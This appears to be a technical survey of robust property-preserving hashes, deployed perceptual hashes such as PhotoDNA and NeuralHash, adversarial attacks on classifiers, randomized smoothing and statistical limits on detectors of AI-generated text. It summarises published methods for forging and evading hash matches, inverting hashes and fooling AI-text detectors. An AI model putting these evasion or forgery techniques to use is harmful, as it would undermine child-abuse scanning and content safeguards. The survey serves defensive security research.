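For exact Hamming distance with a smaller threshold t, Holmgren and colleagues prove that a hash of n-bit inputs needs at least log₂ C(n, t) bits, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t positions out of n. For 1,000-bit inputs, the minimum is 78 bits at t = 10 and 465 bits at t = 100. Tolerating changes to a tenth of the input therefore requires a hash almost half as long as the input.

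The proof also shows that the hash can reveal its input. Suppose someone has h(x) and a string y at distance exactly t from x. They flip one bit of y and run Eval. If x and y differed at that bit, the distance falls to t − 1 and Eval still returns a match; otherwise it rises to t + 1 and Eval returns no match. Testing each bit of y this way reveals all of x. A random y is at distance t with probability C(n, t)/2^n, so if h(x) were too short, this method would guess a random x more often than is possible. An operator who uses such a hash should assume that anyone with a leaked hash and a near copy can recover the original.

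These lower bounds hold even if the attacker knows nothing about h. Nobody has proved that robustness itself requires longer values. With a gap, a non-robust hash can have values whose length does not depend on n or t, but it is unknown whether a robust one can too.

### Schemes for exact Hamming distance

Fleischhacker and Simkin, in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More*, gave the first robust scheme without a gap. They turn a string into a set by mapping each position i to 2i or 2i − 1, depending on the bit. Two strings at distance D become sets that differ in 2D elements. They then form a polynomial whose roots are the set's elements, and the hash consists mainly of that polynomial's values at a few fixed points.

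When Eval divides the values for x by those for y, the polynomials' shared roots cancel out. If few roots remain, Eval can reconstruct the ratio from the stored points. It then checks the result at one more point, r. An attacker who knew r could look for two sets that are far apart but pass the check, so the description of h contains r only in a form from which r should be hard to recover. The proof relies on a new assumption about discrete logarithms. It also requires that whoever draws the function forgets r, which outsiders cannot verify.

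Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, avoid the hidden value, since the description of their function is just a public random string. They use the same sets but store each one in a table, adding a hash of each element to one cell in every row. When Eval subtracts one table from the other, the common elements cancel out. Eval then finds a cell with a single element left, removes that element from the other rows, and repeats until the table is empty or no such cell remains.

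This scheme assumes that the *short integer solution* problem (SIS), which cryptographers have studied for decades, is hard. Given a random matrix A of numbers modulo q, the task is to find a nonzero vector s of small integers with A·s = 0. The scheme's hash values are long. For million-bit inputs, t = 10 and a security parameter of 128, the paper's formula gives about 3.4 million bits, so the scheme compresses only longer inputs.

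Holmgren and colleagues get much closer to the lower bound. The first part of their hash is the linear function P·x, where the matrix P comes from an error-correcting code. If x and y differ in at most t positions, Eval can compute those positions from P·x − P·y. An attacker can easily find strings x and y that are far apart for which this step gives a wrong answer, so the hash has a second part, g(x). The function g is collision resistant, and anyone can compute g(x − y) from g(x) and g(y).

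Eval reconstructs a possible difference e and accepts only if g(e) = g(x − y). If it accepts when x and y are far apart, then e and x − y are different but have the same value under g, so the attacker has found a collision. With a 256-bit g, million-bit inputs and t = 10, the hash value has fewer than 700 bits, and the lower bound is 178 bits.

One suitable g is the linear function A·x modulo q, where A is the random matrix from the SIS problem. Gaussian elimination still finds nonzero vectors z with A·z = 0, but their entries are arbitrary numbers modulo q. The difference between two bit strings contains only −1, 0 and 1, and the SIS assumption is that finding a z of that form is hard. The earlier linear hashes fail because they work modulo 2, where every z is a valid difference.

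Holmgren and colleagues also combine the matrix P with the subset construction to build an exact scheme from any collision-resistant hash family. In the table, n is the input length, t the distance threshold, ℓ the length of the underlying hash value and λ the security parameter.

| Construction | Decides | Assumption | Length of a value, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed subsets | Hamming distance with a gap | any collision-resistant family | ℓ · (t log(n/t) + λ) |
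| Polynomials with a hidden point | exact Hamming distance | new discrete-logarithm assumption | t · λ |
| Table of hashed elements | exact Hamming distance | SIS | t · λ² · log n |
| Error-correcting code and linear g | exact Hamming distance | discrete logarithms or SIS | t log n + ℓ |
| Error-correcting code and hashed subsets | exact Hamming distance | any collision-resistant family | ℓ · (t log(n/t) + λ) |

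Another scheme in the same paper needs no unproven assumption, because h uses new randomness each time it hashes an input. But the scheme protects only against attackers who choose both inputs before seeing either hash value. If a list of hash values leaks, the guarantee no longer covers those values.

### Brightness instead of bits

Hamming distance counts a changed value as one difference, however large the change. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) instead compares pictures by *ℓ1 distance*, the sum of the sizes of all the changes in brightness. The scheme adds up the increases and the decreases separately and requires each total to stay below a limit, with the two limits adding up to about t.

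The hash is again a polynomial, with one factor for each pixel value x_i, raised to the power x_i. It stores only the first t + 1 coefficients, which take about t · log₂ n bits for a picture with n values. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and t = 15,052, the hash has 258,889 bits, or 21.5% of the uncompressed picture's size.

Asghar and colleagues prove that evasion within the limits is impossible: Eval always accepts sufficiently small changes, even if the attacker has the full description of h. They have no such proof for forgery. For pictures chosen independently of h, they estimate the chance of a false match at less than 2^−51, and simulations on small examples support the estimate. They do not rule out that an attacker who knows h could find two different pictures that match, so the scheme is not robust in the full sense that Boyle and colleagues define.

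It is also slow. With pictures of this size divided into 1,000 blocks, the test program needed 0.0128 seconds per block to allow for changes of 1%, and up to 0.2641 seconds for changes of 14%. Processing the blocks one after another would take about 13 seconds per comparison at 1% and more than four minutes at 14%, though they can be processed in parallel. At 13 seconds each, comparing one upload with a million entries would take about 150 days of computing.

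A faster program would help, but the detector would still have to run Eval on every entry. It could look up an upload's value directly if close inputs always had equal values, which *locality-sensitive hashes* are meant to ensure. Holmgren and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that such hashes can't have a negligible error rate for Hamming distance, even when the attacker knows nothing about them.

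### The function still has a public key

Direct-access robustness assumes that someone draws h at random and then publishes it, so h is not an unkeyed function. No single compressing function can satisfy the definition for exact Hamming distance, because any collision leads to a pair that Eval gets wrong, and a short program can print that pair. An operator can draw h when setting up a new list, as with a salt.

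Part of the guarantee holds without a key. In the subset scheme, two close inputs match no matter which exact hash the designer uses, because equal bits always have equal hashes. In the ℓ1 scheme, they match no matter which constants the designer puts into the polynomial. So an attacker with unlimited computing power can't evade either detector without exceeding the tolerance, even if the function is fixed forever.

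Protection from forgery requires either the random draw or an explicit reduction of the kind Rogaway proposed. The subset scheme has such a reduction. Boyle and colleagues note that designers can also construct suitable expander graphs without randomness. Fixing such a graph and using SHA-256 for g gives an unkeyed function. Two inputs that are far apart but match still reveal a SHA-256 collision, so the operator has the same reason to trust this function as to trust SHA-256.

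### Hamming distance is not human similarity

All of these proofs are about a numerical distance, and two pictures that look the same can be far apart by that measure. Raising a pixel's brightness from 127 to 128 is invisible but changes all eight of its bits, from 01111111 to 10000000. Cropping one column of pixels shifts the rest of the picture and can change a large share of its bits.

The ℓ1 distance handles the brightness example better but still doesn't match what people see. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels hashed as a whole, the ℓ1 scheme compresses only if it tolerates an average change of less than half a brightness step per value. Making the whole picture one step brighter, out of 255, exceeds that.

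Two pictures can also differ in few bits but greatly in meaning. A 12-megapixel photograph has 288 million bits at 24 bits per pixel. Replacing a 200-by-200-pixel face with another person's changes at most 960,000 of them, or a third of one percent. A scheme that tolerates this many changed bits is guaranteed to match the original and edited photographs, even though they show different people.

Holmgren and colleagues mention the usual remedy, which is to describe each picture by a list of features it has or lacks and compare the lists by Hamming distance. The proof then covers the lists but not the program that extracts the features. If an attacker makes an innocent picture with the same features as one on the blocklist, the two match even though the hash has worked correctly. Deployed image hashes also depend on feature extraction, and no part of their process has a security proof.

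## Perceptual hashes in use and the collisions found in them

Most research on attacks against deployed image matching concerns PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Farid developed in 2009; PDQ, which Meta released in 2019; and NeuralHash, which Apple introduced in 2021. Each is a single fixed function without a key, and none has a proof like those for Hamming distance.

### What the three functions compute

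All three first convert the picture to a standard form, usually by resizing it to fixed dimensions. They then measure features of the picture and reduce them to a short value. The detector checks whether this value is within a set distance of any listed value.

PDQ follows the design of pHash, an older open-source function described in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, 2020). pHash keeps only the brightness of each pixel, shrinks the picture to a small square, and rewrites it as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then discards the fine patterns. Each remaining pattern gives one bit, which is 1 if the pattern's strength is above the median and 0 otherwise.

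PDQ gives each image a 256-bit hash, and the detector counts the bits that differ between two hashes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that many ordinary edits change less than 10% of a perceptual hash's bits (about 26 bits for PDQ), while most pairs of different pictures differ in more than 30% (about 77 bits).

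Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function called Alleged PhotoDNA, because its outputs equal PhotoDNA's on a large collection of test images. The function adds each pixel's red, green and blue values and otherwise ignores colour. It measures how brightness varies across parts of the picture and returns 1,152 bits, which a detector can treat as 144 numbers from 0 to 255. Microsoft has not disclosed the distance below which it counts two pictures as a match, but researchers have recommended a Euclidean distance between 150 and 175. With any threshold in that range, two pictures match if all 144 numbers differ by 12, which gives a distance of 12 · √144 = 144, but not if they all differ by 15, which gives 180.

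NeuralHash extracts features with a trained neural network instead of hand-written rules. It then multiplies the network's output by a fixed matrix and turns the sign of each of the 96 results into a bit.

### Where platforms use them

PhotoDNA is the main function NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material, uses to detect such images. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, also lists Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord among its users, and the European Commission counted more than 150 organisations using it in 2023. NeuralHash is on all Apple devices, although Apple withdrew its plan to scan photos with it and has not said what NeuralHash does now. US law requires providers to report abuse material they find but not to search for it. In Britain, since March 2025, Ofcom's codes of practice have called for hash matching on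 many services at risk of hosting such images. The British government and the European Union have also proposed *client-side scanning*, in which a user's own device checks pictures before encrypting them.

### False matches among ordinary pictures

Operators have claimed very low error rates. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. The European Commission's report gives PhotoDNA's false-positive rate as at most one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace that figure to a 2019 statement by Farid, in which he didn't explain how he obtained it. NCMEC has claimed a rate of less than one in a trillion. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* advises caution about NCMEC's figure because it may rest partly on mathematical assumptions.

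Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested both functions on unmodified pictures. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and the same number of pictures without people, then searched for pairs that looked different but had matching hashes. They also blurred the faces to various degrees. For NeuralHash, they counted only identical hashes as matches. The last column gives the length of an ideal random hash that would produce about as many false matches.

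| Function and pictures | False matches | Pictures hashed before the first | Equivalent ideal hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, no people | 0 | none found | not estimated |
| NeuralHash, faces | 12 | about 70,000 | 30.7 bits |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred faces | 270 | about 3,100 | 26.0 bits |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 150 | 1 | about 131,000 | 34.2 bits |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 175 | 32 | about 25,000 | 29.2 bits |

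With a good 96-bit hash, the first collision would be expected after about 2^48 pictures. NeuralHash produces collisions much sooner on faces because faces resemble each other, so some bits nearly always have the same value and others tend to change together. For unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits had the value 1 in less than 35% or more than 65% of hashes. This imbalance alone would reduce the expected number of pictures only to 2^43.5, so most of the reduction comes from dependence between the bits.

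The paper's headline error rates are hard to compare with the operators' claims. Each rate is the share of pictures whose hash matches that of any other picture in the collection, so it rises as the collection grows, to an estimated 5.46% for 100 million faces under NeuralHash. An operator needs to know how often a new upload will match the list. At NeuralHash's 30.7 bits, two different faces match about once in 1.7 billion pairs. If a list held a million faces, about one in 1,700 uploads of an unlisted face would match an entry. For PhotoDNA at threshold 150, the rate would be about one in 20,000, though that estimate is based on a single false match.

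Even these rates are far above one in 50 billion. They may not hold for abuse images, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to any and their collection consists mostly of frontal portraits. But Apple reproduced all their NeuralHash results, and the two researchers confirm that their PhotoDNA results apply to the version now in use.

At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA also missed 17.8% of the pairs that should have matched, and at the stricter threshold of 150 it missed 24.1%. Some of those pairs were separate photographs showing nearly the same pose, so the miss rate for true copies may be lower.

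### Pictures built to match

A false-match rate is an average over a sample of pictures, but an attacker needs only one picture on which the function fails. Tests on ordinary photographs can miss such a picture, just as tests on random files miss a collision that a designer planted.

In 2020, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer measured accidental and deliberate matches for nine hash functions, three simple and six based on neural networks, all with 256-bit values. They used pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection. Accidental matches occurred at a rate of at most 0.2%. When the attacker knew the function and could make small changes to one picture, between 94.1% and 100% of attempts gave it exactly the same value as an unrelated picture. For pHash, the accidental rate rounded to zero and the attack succeeded in 97.3% of cases.

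Perceptual hashes are vulnerable because they tolerate edits. The hash changes gradually as the picture changes, so an attacker who knows the function can tell whether an edit has brought the hash closer to the target. With SHA-256, a failed attempt at a match doesn't help the attacker choose the next one.

Researchers have also forced matches in deployed functions. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, did so in NeuralHash within months of its announcement. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (2023) calls their attacks functional and realistic, based on tests with 10,000 images. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple’s NeuralHash*, then found that NeuralHash is approximately linear, a weakness it shares with the older distance-preserving hashes that Boyle and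 colleagues rejected. They could produce near-matches just by submitting images and reading the resulting hash values.

PhotoDNA took longer to break because outsiders had no mathematical description of it. Earlier attacks took hours on parallel machines and produced only near-matches. Deryck and colleagues used their own description to produce exact matches, including matches for a given picture, in seconds or minutes on a laptop. Their success rates were at or close to 100%. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the deployed version.

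The remaining justification for relying on SHA-256 is that nobody knows how to find collisions in it. These results show that PhotoDNA and NeuralHash lack that justification. An explicit reduction from an attack on a system to a collision in either hash therefore protects the operator no better than a reduction to a collision in MD5.

An attacker can also forge a match between an offending picture and an innocent one of their choice, then get the offending picture added to the list so that the detector flags the innocent one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human review against such collisions. Reviewers have to look at the uploads that match, because the planted entry really is offending and checking new entries alone won't expose the attack.

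### Attackers who can only submit pictures

Madden and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger from attackers who don't know the function. They attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash using 100 ImageNet pictures, with at most about 5,000 queries per picture and a strict limit on visible distortion. An attempt to imitate another picture counted as a success only if fewer than 10% of the hash bits still differed, and no attempt succeeded against any of the three functions. They point out that earlier successes against PhotoDNA and PDQ took between 600,000 and two million queries, distorted the pictures more, and allowed up to 30% of the bits to differ.

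This is good evidence that a platform gains something by keeping its function on its own servers and limiting queries. We can infer little from it about functions on users' devices, where an attacker can run as many queries as their computer allows. Madden and colleagues left out attackers with full knowledge because the functions were proprietary. That assumption no longer holds for PhotoDNA, which Deryck and colleagues have since described.

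### Hardening and certification

Evasion is generally easier than forgery, because the attacker only has to move a picture's hash value away from one entry, not onto another. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an operator can prevent evasion without replacing the hash. The study covered eight perceptual hashes, including NeuralHash, with 300 pairs of matching pictures for each. The stronger attackers knew the hash, the threshold and the defence, but not the random noise the defence draws for each comparison.

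The defence has two parts. In *smoothing*, the detector repeatedly adds random noise to both pictures and compares their hashes, then takes the majority result. In *hardening*, the operator slightly alters a picture before publishing it so that later copies match it more reliably.

Sun and colleagues allowed the attackers three amounts of change, measured as Euclidean distances of 40, 90 and 180 between pictures of 512 by 512 pixels with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, these equal changing every colour value by about 12, 26 and 52 steps out of 255. Without the defence, attackers who knew the function succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, and the smallest amount was enough for every picture against most of the hashes. With both parts of the defence, they succeeded 0.09% of the time at the smallest amount, 4.6% at the middle and 30.8% at the largest, which damages the picture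 much more visibly.

The results varied by hash. Averaged over the three amounts, attacks still worked 20.6% of the time against NeuralHash. The defence also made one hash miss 23.6% of copies with ordinary edits such as cropping and rotation, up from 0.5%.

A list of illegal images can't use the whole defence, because no operator can harden an abuse picture before an offender first shares it. With smoothing alone, the average success rate was 43.8%. Smoothing also adds noise to the listed picture, so the operator must keep either the picture itself or the hashes of many noisy copies, instead of one hash per picture.

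Smoothing does provide a guarantee against every possible attack within a certain distance. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the noisy comparisons give a match, no change to the upload smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the majority against a match. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.1 and 5,000 comparisons per pair. When all 5,000 agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9986, which gives R = 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly this value, so the result says more about the amount of noise and the number of comparisons than about the hashes.

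The guaranteed distance is also much smaller than the changes the attackers made. A distance of 0.3 allows a change of one step in about 5,800 of the picture's 786,432 colour values. Making the whole picture one step brighter far exceeds it. The experiments suggest that the defence holds for much larger changes, but a better attack could show otherwise.

Sun and colleagues also tested each hash on 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures. Five of the protected hashes, including NeuralHash, gave no false matches. A version of PDQ that other researchers had retrained for certified robustness matched all 2,000 pairs, with or without the defence, so its perfect score against evasion is worthless. The sample was too small to detect error rates of one in a million, and the study did not test forged matches. The formula also applies to forged matches, since a majority against a match is equally stable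 within the distance R, but a forger can alter an innocent picture by far more than 0.3 before anyone notices.

### Whether to hide the function

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer concluded that an operator must not publish the hashing algorithm. They would also withhold general details such as the training data or the type of network, because their attacks often carried over between hashes built on related networks. Microsoft follows a similar policy with PhotoDNA, whose users must sign non-disclosure agreements.

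Secrecy fails once the function runs on other people's devices. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash's network and matrix from an iPhone and ran PhotoDNA with leaked code. They conclude that operators cannot keep a client-side function secret and should publish its design and the tests behind any claimed error rate. They found false matches without needing to know how either function works, so secrecy had mainly kept independent reviewers from seeing the problem.

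*Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests obfuscating the code, running it in a protected part of the processor, and changing the hash function from time to time. The first two measures delay an attacker. Changing the function would make earlier forgeries useless, but the report warns that an operator may be unable to move an existing database to a new function. Organisations that share only hash values may no longer have the original pictures.

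Longer hash values would reduce accidental matches but reveal more about the listed pictures. Deryck and colleagues recovered the rough shapes of a picture from its PhotoDNA value, which contradicts the claim that the function is irreversible. But Madden and colleagues' reconstructions failed for varied pictures, and the faces they recovered from PhotoDNA values were unrecognisable.

Apple's 2021 plan used two independent perceptual hashes, and outsiders could extract only the first, NeuralHash. The phone would compare NeuralHash values with an encrypted list, and Apple could decrypt reduced copies of the matching pictures only after about 30 matches from one account. Its servers would then check those copies with the second hash, which Apple did not publish. Only pictures that matched under both hashes would go to a human reviewer.

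The second hash acts as a secret. An attacker can build a picture that matches under NeuralHash and confirm the match on their own computer, but cannot test whether it also matches under the second hash, which runs on the server. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's experiments support this approach, provided the two functions are different enough. They found that pictures built to match under a simple hash rarely matched under one based on a neural network, and vice versa, and recommended using one of each.

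But the second hash does not protect against evasion, because a picture that evades NeuralHash on the phone never reaches it. The second hash would also be much harder to replace after a leak than a random secret key.

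## Classifiers whose code or weights the attacker has

The security game for a classifier has to be about finding an input that it misclassifies, because the operator worries about wrong answers. Collision resistance is the wrong goal because at least two of any three inputs get the same yes-or-no answer, and a good classifier gives every harmless picture the same answer.

### The error-finding game

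Let f be the classifier and c(x) the true label of an item x, which is 1 if f should flag x and 0 if it should not. The attacker receives f and has to find any x for which f(x) ≠ c(x). Such an x is an evasion if c(x) is 1 and a forgery if c(x) is 0.

For a fixed f, this game has the same flaw as the unkeyed definition of collision resistance, since a short program can print a stored error. But unlike a compressing hash function, which always has collisions, a classifier may have no errors to store, because f could equal c. The claim "no efficient program finds an error in f" can therefore be true, but only if f is right on every input short enough to store, which nobody expects of a network trained on examples.

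Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define a game with a random challenge, much like the definitions of second-preimage resistance. A challenger trains a classifier f on random examples, then draws a new example x with label y and gives both to the attacker. The attacker may change up to b positions of x, and wins if f gives the altered example a label other than y. The classifier may also report tampering, in which case the attacker loses. In the basic game the attacker can only query f, but in a stronger version the attacker gets f's full description.

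A stored error is of little use in this game because it must lie within b changes of a random x. A stored change can be more useful because it may work on many inputs. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found a crude example for detectors of AI-generated text. For each detector, they took the human-written passage it rated most likely to be machine-written and added it to the start of other human-written texts. All the detectors became worse at telling human from machine text. The change is large, but every word is still human-written, so one stored passage can produce many forgeries.

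### Whether random training supplies a key

Training involves random choices, such as which examples and starting weights to use. These choices could be treated as the key, and the trained network as a draw from a family. Garg and colleagues' game allows for this because training takes place inside the game. An attacker whose program was written before training can't have looked up that particular network's errors.

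With a well-designed hash family, a collision under one key is almost certainly useless under another. Separately trained networks are much less independent than that. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's attacks often carried over between perceptual hashes built on related networks. If most networks trained for a task share an error, an attacker can store an input that causes it before anyone trains the next one. Retraining a classifier is therefore a poor substitute for drawing a new salt.

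The draw also happens only once, and attackers can then work on the finished weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that an attacker can usually find a change, too small to see, that makes the network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. Researchers have proposed many defences that seemed to work, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. The most successful is *adversarial training*, which adds attack examples to the training data. Even when it seems to work, the evidence is usually only that a particular attack found no error.

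A keyed definition of security makes sense for classifiers, but ordinary networks do not meet it. Their main problem is that people know how to find their errors, and a random key does not change that.

### Labels that nobody can compute

To justify trust in a fixed classifier f, an explicit reduction would have to turn any error in f into a solution to a problem that people can't solve, such as finding a SHA-256 collision. Nobody knows such a reduction for a network that sorts photographs, and there is no obvious reason why a misclassified photograph would help anyone find a collision.

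What counts as an error must also be clear. Checking a claimed error requires the correct label c(x), which often has no computable definition. If someone could write a fast program for c, the operator would use it as the detector. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) represent the harmfulness of an AI system's answer by an oracle that neither the system nor the filter can query.

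A detector of AI-generated text can't always determine the correct label from the text alone, because a person and a language model can write the same string. It should flag "Thank you for your email", for example, only when a model wrote it.

Garg and colleagues avoid computing c for the altered item by comparing the classifier's answer with the original's label y, assuming that b changes don't alter the true label. The challenger can choose y first and then have a generative model produce a matching x. If training and sampling are efficient, anyone who claims to have an attack can prove it by playing the game and winning more often than the definition allows. But the game doesn't cover items that an attacker writes from scratch. If a small change does alter the true label, the game counts a correct answer as an error.

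### Certified distances

Some guarantees hold whatever the attacker knows, because they prove that no error exists within a certain distance of a correctly classified item. Stored answers and unlimited computing power don't help an attacker within that distance. The best-known way to get such a guarantee for large networks is *randomized smoothing*, which Sun and colleagues applied to perceptual hashes.

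Cohen and colleagues turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify a picture, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy picture. Suppose that f returns the most likely class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every picture at a Euclidean distance of less than

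R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the classifier that would be easiest to fool. If the attacker shifts the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all classifiers that return the right class with probability p_A before the shift, the worst one divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of returning the right class after the shift is

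Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ).

In the example, this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.74 at a distance of 0.32 and reaches 0.5 at 0.64. Any other classifier does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumptions about how f works. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the largest possible, because for any larger shift, some classifier with the same probabilities changes its smoothed answer.

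Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the operator estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) states that a certified class and radius are correct with probability at least 1 − α, where the operator chooses α.

The detector also needs fresh noise for each upload. If the operator made the function fixed by reusing a stored set of noise patterns, an attacker who had those patterns could look for a picture that fools f on most of them, even if f would be right under most other noise. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about probabilities over all noise.

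### Small distances and changes of meaning

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table shows the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without an attack, and the share it labels correctly with a certificate for the given distance.

| Certified distance | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
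| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger distances but makes the pictures harder to recognise. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. The radius of 0.64 in the earlier example, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, changes each value by less than half a step.

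Edits that change what a picture shows are usually much larger. Replacing a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, perhaps a face or a flag, so that each colour value in it changes by 50 steps gives a distance of about 17. Edits that don't change the meaning can be large too. Garg and colleagues object to certified defences in general because an attacker can go beyond the certified distance and fool the classifier with a picture that looks the same to a person.

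The mismatch is even clearer with text. A paraphrase may change nearly every word of a sentence without changing its meaning, while deleting the single word "not" reverses the meaning. A distance large enough to include paraphrases therefore also includes texts that mean the opposite.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* measures an attack's strength by how far from the altered picture the smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer. A forged picture can therefore have a certified radius, and recompressing it slightly won't remove the false alarm.

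Later researchers have adapted smoothing to certify regions of other shapes, and some have proved limits on what it can achieve, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still called smoothing the state of the art for Euclidean distance between pictures.

### Tasks whose robustness relies on signatures

Smoothing protects against attackers with unlimited computing power. Cryptography achieves more by protecting only against attackers with limited computing power. Garg and colleagues constructed an artificial task to answer whether classifiers could do the same.

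One construction starts with any classifier that small changes can fool. Whoever creates an item x for the new task also generates a pair of keys, signs x, and attaches the signature and the verification key. The new classifier checks the signature and, if it is valid, labels x as the old one would. Otherwise, it reports tampering.

An attacker who alters x needs a new signature, which they can't feasibly forge without the signing key. They could try to replace the verification key with one of their own and sign the altered x. To prevent this, the creator encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code. If the code can correct 1,000 changed bits, an attacker limited to 1,000 changes can't make the classifier read a different key.

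An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a small change that fools the old classifier and then search for a matching signature. The signature is short, so the total change is still small. Errors therefore still exist near the items, but nobody can find them without breaking the signature scheme.

This is an explicit reduction, because a successful attack produces a forged signature. The classifier is one fixed program with no key, and the randomness comes from the keys that each item carries.

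The protection covers only small changes to items that somebody else has signed. Someone who writes a harmful text from scratch can generate their own keys and sign it, and the new classifier is then as easy to fool as the old one. Ordinary photographs and texts usually carry no signature. Garg and colleagues present the task only as the first proof that computational hardness can help a classifier, and leave open whether it can help with practical problems such as image classification.

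Limiting the attacker to efficient computation doesn't help with every task. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody studied inputs whose positions are independent of each other, and measured changes by Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ. They showed that an efficient attacker can find errors by changing only a small share of the positions.

### Hardness that works against the defender

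Computational hardness can also keep the operator from obtaining a robust classifier. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues gave an example in which each item is a bit followed by a long string. Items in one class have the bit 0 and a string from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Items in the other class have the bit 1 and a truly random string.

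Anyone can classify unaltered items by reading the first bit. But an attacker can set that bit to 0 in every item, and the classifier then has to distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones. A secret piece of information called a *trapdoor* makes this feasible, so a robust classifier exists, but nobody can learn it from examples if the pseudorandom generator is secure.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, 2019) noticed that the efficient version of this classifier tolerates only a few changed bits, because it tries every way of undoing the changes. They used error-correcting codes to construct tasks for which an efficient classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits, but learning any useful robust classifier is infeasible. They assumed only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy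 to compute but hard to invert. They also proved that some other tasks have a slow robust classifier but no efficient one.

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task yields a one-way function. They would be very surprised if ordinary image recognition contained hidden cryptography of this kind. They suggest that for natural tasks with an efficient robust classifier, a fast way to learn one probably exists and people haven't found it yet.

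They point out a gap in this hopeful argument. Their definition of "hard to learn" requires a single efficient attacker who defeats every classifier that anyone can efficiently learn. If each classifier needs a different attack, the task may not yield a one-way function. The theorem also does not supply the missing learning method, so an operator can't use it to make a classifier safer.

### A statistical limit for detectors of AI text

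Detectors of AI-generated text have a further limit that holds regardless of computing power. Let M be the distribution of machine-written text and H that of human-written text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines the *total variation distance* TV between M and H as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

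A detector flags some set of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. If TV is 0.4 and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of human texts, no detector can catch more than 41% of machine texts.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which is the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1. The AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share caught against the share of false alarms. The curve can't rise more than TV above the diagonal and can't exceed 1, and from the area under these limits Sadasivan and colleagues get

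AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.4, this is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.82. They point out that a plagiarism detector should catch at least 90% of machine texts with at most 1% false alarms, which requires a TV of at least 0.89.

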